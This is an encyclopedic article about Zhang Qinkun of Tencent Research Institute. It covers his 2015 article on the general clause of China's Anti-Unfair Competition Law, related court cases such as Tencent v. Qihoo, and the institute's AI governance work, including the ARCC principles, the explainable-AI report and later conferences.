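# Zhang Qinkun of Tencent Research Institute: career and work on internet law and AI governance

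## Education, posts at Tencent and work on internet law up to 2016

Zhang Qinkun (张钦坤) is best known as secretary-general (秘书长) of Tencent Research Institute, the in-house policy institute of Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat. A 2015 law journal article under Zhang's name discusses a problem that Chinese courts often faced in that decade. When one internet company's software interferes with another's and no specific article of the competition statute covers the conduct, a judge has to decide whether a broad clause about good faith and business ethics is enough to forbid it.

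Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院) describes itself in Porchlight Books' *Caict* as a public strategy research unit of Tencent that uses the company's products and data to study the development of the internet. It has close ties to Tencent's lawyers. Its chairman, Guo Kaitian, led its formation and has overseen the company's legal affairs and public policy since September 2007, according to HKUST's undated biography, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. The speaker notes for Stanford Law School's *14th Annual Stanford E-Commerce Best Practices Conference* also list public policy among the duties of Tencent's general counsel, Brent Irvin; the Chinese version instead has "public strategy research", which is close to the institute's description of itself. The dean (院长), Si Xiao, also known as Jason Si, directs Tencent's industry analysis and policy research. The Family Online Safety Institute's undated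 profile, *Jason Si*, lists him simultaneously as dean, vice general legal counsel and director of Tencent's Public Strategy Research Department.

Si earned his doctorate in law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where Guo had earned a bachelor's degree, and wrote mostly on legal and public questions about the Chinese internet industry. His responsibilities have since widened. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a curriculum vitae, lists him as a Tencent vice president as well as dean, covering the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology, and no longer lists a post in the legal department. It also lists his work starting Tencent's Tech for Social Good project and editing the journal *Internet Frontiers*.

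Biographies giving Zhang Qinkun's education, earlier posts at Tencent or date of appointment are hard to find. The transcript of *Thoughts on Chinese Safe Harbor Rules* (Si, 2014), a guest lecture to a copyright class at Stanford Law School, lists Si as deputy general counsel of Tencent and secretary-general of an "Internet and Society Research Institute" (互联网与社会研究院). Tencent Research Institute has the transcript on its website, so the Internet and Society Research Institute may well have been its forerunner. If so, Si was secretary-general in 2014 and Zhang probably took over the title later.

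The institute's programme for a conference in December 2016 does little to narrow this down. Tencent Research Institute's *2016北大-斯坦福-牛津互联网法律政策与公共政策研讨会* (2016) lists sessions on privacy, platform liability, copyright and the legal problems of AI at a meeting with Peking, Stanford and Oxford universities. It includes Irvin, Si and a third Tencent speaker, Victor Jiang, but not Zhang. However, the programme lists only speakers, and it also omits Cao Jianfeng, who was a research fellow at the institute from 2015 according to Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*.

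### The 2015 article and the general clause

Zhang's article *反不正当竞争法一般条款适用的逻辑分析* (roughly "A logical analysis of how the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law applies") appeared in the third issue of 2015 of *知识产权* (*Intellectual Property*). *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, a 2025 article on how much protection the clause should give, cites it in a footnote beside Wu Jun's 2016 study of how courts use the clause. The footnote doesn't list Zhang's employer, so identifying the author as Tencent's Zhang is an inference from the name and the subject, though a fairly safe one. The citation also doesn't show what Zhang argued, so the discussion below covers the problem named in the title and the debate around it.

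The general clause is Article 2 of the statute. A court applies it, in the definition used by *關於《反不正當競爭法》一般條款法律適用規則研究*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, when it rests a finding of unfair competition directly on Article 2 and not on one of the specific provisions. Wei (2025), in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, prints the text as it stood from 2019. Businesses must act voluntarily, equally, fairly and in good faith, and must respect the law and business ethics. Unfair competition is then conduct in the course of business that

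- violates "this law",
- disrupts the order of market competition, and
- harms the lawful rights and interests of other businesses or of consumers.

The first condition raises a logical problem. If "this law" means the specific articles, such as those on passing off and trade secrets, a judge who finds no breach of them has nothing left to decide, and Article 2 is only a preamble. If the principles in Article 2 are themselves rules a business can break, the clause can reach any conduct, and the case depends entirely on what "good faith" and "business ethics" require of, say, a browser maker. Chinese practice has moved between these readings. Li Hongjiang (李洪江) and Lü Ting (吕婷), in *《反不正当竞争法》第二条的谦抑性适用*, describe a shift since 1993 from a closed reading to an open one, and then from bold to restrained use of the clause.

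Tencent had a large stake in the open reading. A year before Zhang's article came out, the Supreme People's Court decided the company's suit against Qihoo, the maker of the 360 security software. According to *2014 年中国法院 10 大知识产权案件简介*, a digest of leading cases from the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), Qihoo released a program called 360 Koukou Bodyguard (扣扣保镖) for users of Tencent's QQ. Once installed, it ran a "health check" on QQ, warned in red letters of serious problems and offered a one-click repair in green. It treated the absence of Qihoo's own 360 Safe Guard as a danger to the computer. The repair replaced QQ's security screen with Qihoo's.

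The Guangdong High Court found both unfair competition and commercial disparagement, and ordered Qihoo to apologise publicly and pay 5 million yuan. The Supreme People's Court upheld the ruling. It started from the premise that businesses may ordinarily choose their own business model to suit the market and consumers, then considered Tencent's model, which offered QQ for free. The statute had a specific article on disparagement but none on tampering with a rival's working software, so that part of the case had to rest on the general principles of Article 2. Tencent's win is relevant background to anything its employees, including Zhang, wrote about Article 2 in 2015, whatever position they took.

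Courts relied heavily on the premise about business models in later cases. When browsers offered to block advertisements on video sites, courts held the blocking unfair because it damaged the sites' "free plus advertising" model. *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度* objects that this protects the existing model. Had the courts tolerated the blocking, video sites might have moved to a model that viewers liked better, or advertisers might have made advertisements worth watching. This is conjecture, and it is as easy to imagine the sites putting everything behind a subscription. Still, the paper identifies a real gap in the courts' reasoning, because a loss to the plaintiff shows that competition took place but not that it was unfair.

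Courts have also used Article 2 to add protection where copyright law gives none. The same paper describes a ruling against a novelist who had reused elements of another writer's work in a modern campus novel, in which the court used this general clause to give protection beyond copyright. It also discusses Feilin v. Baidu, the first Chinese case on AI-generated material, in which a Beijing law firm sued over a report that software had helped to produce. The court held that only a natural person can create a work, so it denied copyright in the software's text. But it added that the text was not free for anyone to use and that whoever had invested in it deserved some protection. With copyright excluded, that protection could apparently come only from the general clause. The paper criticizes the court for assuming that some protection was due without asking whether the clause should provide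 it, or how much.

News aggregation raised a similar boundary question in the years when Zhang was writing. Tencent Research Institute's overview of internet law in 2014 describes a dispute among Chinese scholars over apps that link to other publishers' stories. Some held that liability depends on whose server stores the text (the "server standard"), others that it depends on whom the reader takes to be providing it (the "user standard"). The case of the news app Toutiao intensified the dispute. The overview also found that the rules of online competition were becoming clearer and more detailed with each judgment, and that courts were starting to treat consumers' interests as worth protecting. The overview is unsigned, and nothing connects Zhang to it by name.

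For direct interference between products, judges developed a narrower test than "business ethics": a company may not interfere with another's product unless the public interest makes it necessary (非公益必要不干扰原则). A security program that disables a genuine virus passes this test easily. One that replaces a rival's screen with its own is harder to justify, because users could be safe without the replacement. *商品与销售方式二分视角下不正当竞争行为的类型化*, an article on how to classify unfair conduct, accepts the test only in some cases. Under its approach, if a company has built up a protected interest through long trade in a product, others should not interfere with it. If the conduct disturbs only a particular way of selling, the law should allow it unless the public interest requires a ban. Ad blocking seems to belong in the second group, which would reverse the results in the video cases. People in Zhang's circle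 were questioning the test by 2016. At the December conference, Li Decheng, a lawyer in private practice, gave a talk reconsidering a principle of non-intervention unless necessary.

### The same question after 2015

Both courts and the legislature tried to replace case-by-case appeals to Article 2 with more specific rules. According to *涉网络不正当竞争纠纷案件典型案例分析*, a case survey by the law firm Guantao, in 2016 the Haidian District Court in Beijing published a study of its online competition cases and the Beijing High Court issued guidelines for trying internet intellectual property disputes. The 2017 revision of the statute then added an "internet clause" against conduct that hinders or disrupts a network product or service that another business lawfully provides. A case like Tencent's against Qihoo would now fall under this clause. The survey describes the clause as unusual because the statute's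 other rules applied to every industry. It distinguishes the conduct the clause covers from older wrongs now committed online, such as false advertising, and finds that the typical disputes are between makers of browsers, input methods, security software and media players, or between these companies and video sites.

Scholars criticized the internet clause. Jiang Ge (蔣舸), in *《反不正當競爭法》網路條款的反思與解釋*, argues that the legislature turned a handful of decided cases into categories without considering when categories are useful. Jiang considers a detailed rule useful when it saves courts more effort than it takes to design, and thinks the internet clause does not. Jiang therefore argues that courts should apply the clause only to conduct its text unambiguously covers. For other conduct, Jiang proposes first interpreting the older, settled provisions according to their function, then cautiously writing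 new specific rules where they are needed, and finally accepting the general clause for the small remainder. The classification article reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It finds that neither the 2017 revision nor the 2022 draft amendments supplied a test of what makes conduct unlawful, so the internet clause amounts to a list of precedents.

The courts have done some of the narrowing. After 2017, judges disagreed about which article applied to companies that used someone else's registered trademark in their business name. Many applied Article 6, which specifically covers confusion, while quite a few went straight to Article 2, the general clause. The law firm Han Kun points out that the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the statute assigned these cases to Article 6. That removes them from the general clause without clarifying what the clause means.

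Wei shows that the revision in force since 15 October 2025 keeps the old list of principles in Article 2 and adds only a duty to take part in market competition fairly. Judges assessing ad blockers still have to work out what "fairly" means.

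## Work on AI governance and public roles since 2017

Zhang's work on AI is much harder to trace than the 2015 article on competition law. Tencent Research Institute has addressed AI ethics, explainable AI and the effects of AI on work, but it is hard to find publications or speeches on these subjects by Zhang, either alone or with the dean, Si Xiao, or Cao Jianfeng (Jeff Cao), who worked on AI law and ethics at the institute until 2026. A secretary-general may well shape an institute's work without signing it, but it would be a mistake to read the institute's positions as Zhang's own views on AI regulation, liability, copyright or safety.

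A credit for Zhang is most likely to appear in the contributor lists of the 2017 book *人工智能* (*Artificial Intelligence*), which the institute wrote with partners, and of its 2022 report on explainable AI.

### The ARCC principles

The institute's best-known contribution to AI ethics began with Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, who proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si translated and elaborated the four principles as "ARCC", pronounced "ark", and compared them to Noah's Ark. In an undated summary, the institute credits Ma and Si and doesn't mention Zhang.

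"Available" means that developers should bring AI to as many people as possible, so that it doesn't widen the gap between those who have technology and those who don't. They should also respect human dignity and cultural diversity, and make their algorithms fair. Fairness means checking that data are accurate, up to date, complete and representative, then using technical measures to find and remove bias. Suggested ways of doing this include impact assessments, audits and ethics boards. It makes some sense to put fairness under availability, because a speech recognition system that fails on a regional accent is not much use to the people who speak that way, even if they can download it for free.

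According to the institute, a reliable system withstands cyberattacks, avoids unintended consequences and has been rigorously tested. The institute also says developers should build in privacy protection from the design stage. The principle also covers "digital security, physical security, and political security". The summary doesn't define political security, and it is unclear how a developer would test for it.

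The principle of comprehensibility calls for explaining decisions that AI makes or helps to make, in preference to disclosing the technology itself. How much a person should learn depends on who they are, how much they understand, and the company's intellectual property. For example, if a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, a rejected applicant might learn which facts counted against the application, while an auditor might see test results and details of the data. Neither would necessarily see the code. Users should also know an AI system's purpose and limitations, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and get relief if it harms them.

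This is a workable compromise for a company with trade secrets, and most applicants would get little from the code anyway. But an applicant can't check whether the bank's explanation matches what the model did, so the principle relies heavily on audits, without specifying who should carry them out or what they may inspect. It also calls for explanations only "where appropriate", which gives the company considerable discretion over when it must provide one.

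"Controllable" means, first, that humans keep effective control and that AI endangers neither individuals nor the species. Developers should also set boundaries on where they apply AI and ensure that its benefits substantially outweigh the "controllable risks". This test helps little with risks that nobody yet knows how to control. For these cases, or at least the most extreme of them, the institute adds a precautionary principle that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence must serve the interests of humanity. The principle describes a desired outcome but gives developers no procedure, such as a test that a model must pass before training continues.

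The four principles can also conflict. A developer usually needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but a strict approach to privacy would discourage collecting it. ARCC does not rank the principles. Judges had a similar difficulty with the general clause of competition law.

The institute calls ethics "just the beginning" and describes a spectrum of rules, from social conventions and self-regulation through standards and regulations to criminal and international law. It doesn't specify which kind of rule should apply to each of its four principles, so a company could accept all four and still oppose making any of them binding.

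Tencent also has company-wide Responsible AI Principles, based on its Tech for Good mission. When introducing them, Tencent describes AI partly as an aid to governance, which it uses to improve privacy protection, data security, internal controls and supply chain management. Using AI for governance is different from governing AI. A system that monitors for data leaks can itself be biased or hard to explain, and ARCC would apply to it as much as to a consumer product.

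### The 2022 report on explainable AI

A separate publication later covered comprehensibility. Tencent Research Institute announced it on 21 January 2022 in *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022). The announcement's full title describes the work as China's first report on explainable AI and a detailed account of the ideas and practice of opening the algorithmic "black box".

Explainable AI covers methods for showing why a system gave a particular output and duties to provide such explanations. The black box problem arises because a neural network's output depends on very many learned values. An engineer can inspect all of them and still not know why the network turned down a loan. One solution is to use a simpler model whose steps a person can follow, though it may be less accurate. Another is to keep the complex model and estimate afterwards which inputs mattered most, for example by changing the applicant's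 income and seeing whether the answer changes. This second method can produce a convincing but wrong explanation, which matters under a policy of preferring explanations to technical disclosure.

In a corporate report that April, Tencent (2022) attributed the work to its "cross-disciplinary AI research team" and said it was meant to promote explainable and responsible AI. Tencent called the publication China's first *industry* report on the subject, a narrower claim than the one in the institute's title. It mentioned the publication among the company's social achievements, right after a project to make speech clearer for people with cochlear implants. Tencent thus presented explainability to investors and the public as a social contribution, although explanations also matter to a company that has to defend its algorithms to regulators and users.

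Neither Tencent's corporate report nor the institute's announcement credits individuals. A cross-disciplinary team probably included lawyers as well as engineers, so Zhang may have contributed, but this is not established.

### Cao Jianfeng and the work on generative AI

Cao is a more likely contributor. According to his Berggruen Institute biography, he led the planning and writing of more than a dozen industry reports on the development and governance of the internet and AI. The biography doesn't list the reports, so it is unclear whether they include the one on explainable AI. Cao has a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. He left Tencent Research Institute in 2026 and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School.

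An older World Economic Forum profile of Jeff Jianfeng Cao lists his interests at the institute as AI ethics, platform regulation, data protection, and blockchain and metaverse regulation. A newer biography puts AI safety and governance first and omits blockchain and the metaverse. Cao sits on the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and is an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. He has spoken at technical conferences such as IJCAI and at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

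By early 2023, the institute was turning to generative AI. That January, it held a roundtable with seven Chinese scholars, and it published the discussion in Chinese on its WeChat blog. *The Future of AIGC & ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Pekingnology, introduces the roundtable and highlights a remark that a few American research institutions were doing most of the work and leading the field. The newsletter recommends the blog for its "valuable non-Tencent content". Because the institute was hosting outside scholars, their remarks don't establish its own position, let alone Zhang's.

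Cao represented the institute at a two-day conference in Hong Kong that December. The programme, HKU Faculty of Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), lists him on a panel about ethics compliance with Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven and Marcelo Thompson of the University of Hong Kong. China had issued interim measures on generative AI services and was building an ethics review system for science and technology. The panel's questions were mainly about how the review system had worked so far, whether there had been any enforcement, and what companies found difficult about complying. Honest answers from a company researcher may reveal where the company falls short.

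A separate panel discussed copyright, the subject closest to Zhang's earlier field. It considered whether training a model on protected works infringes copyright or counts as fair use, and whether anyone can own the output. The court in the Feilin case faced the second question. The speakers came from Peking University, Harvard, Microsoft and the law firm GEN. Tencent had no speaker on this panel, and Zhang does not appear on the programme.

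### The 2026 forum

The institute's May 2026 forum with the University of Hong Kong (HKU) law faculty focused on how AI affects working life. HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) reports that over 300 people attended. The forum was named after AI&Society, a standing project of the institute. HKU was a natural partner because Si also holds a research fellowship there, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

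Si gave a keynote on individual experience and organisational change in the AI era. *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*, a research report released at the forum, covers how AI changes organisations. The title suggests that it deals with how companies can turn one employee's gains from AI into gains for a whole team. The case studies came from Laiye Technology, Workstream and Tencent's own WorkBuddy, so Tencent had a commercial as well as a research interest in the subject.

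The event also covered governance. The other keynote, by Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania, is titled "An international perspective on AI governance" in the Chinese text, although the English text says it was about AI and employment. A closing session on AI in medicine considered its ethical limits. According to the law faculty, participants agreed that society should be open, cautious and collaborative in adopting AI and should keep improving its governance frameworks. That position is uncontroversial and leaves practical questions open, such as what a hospital should tell a patient about an AI diagnosis.

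The law faculty's account doesn't mention Zhang, and public appearances by Zhang elsewhere in 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether Zhang was still secretary-general by then.
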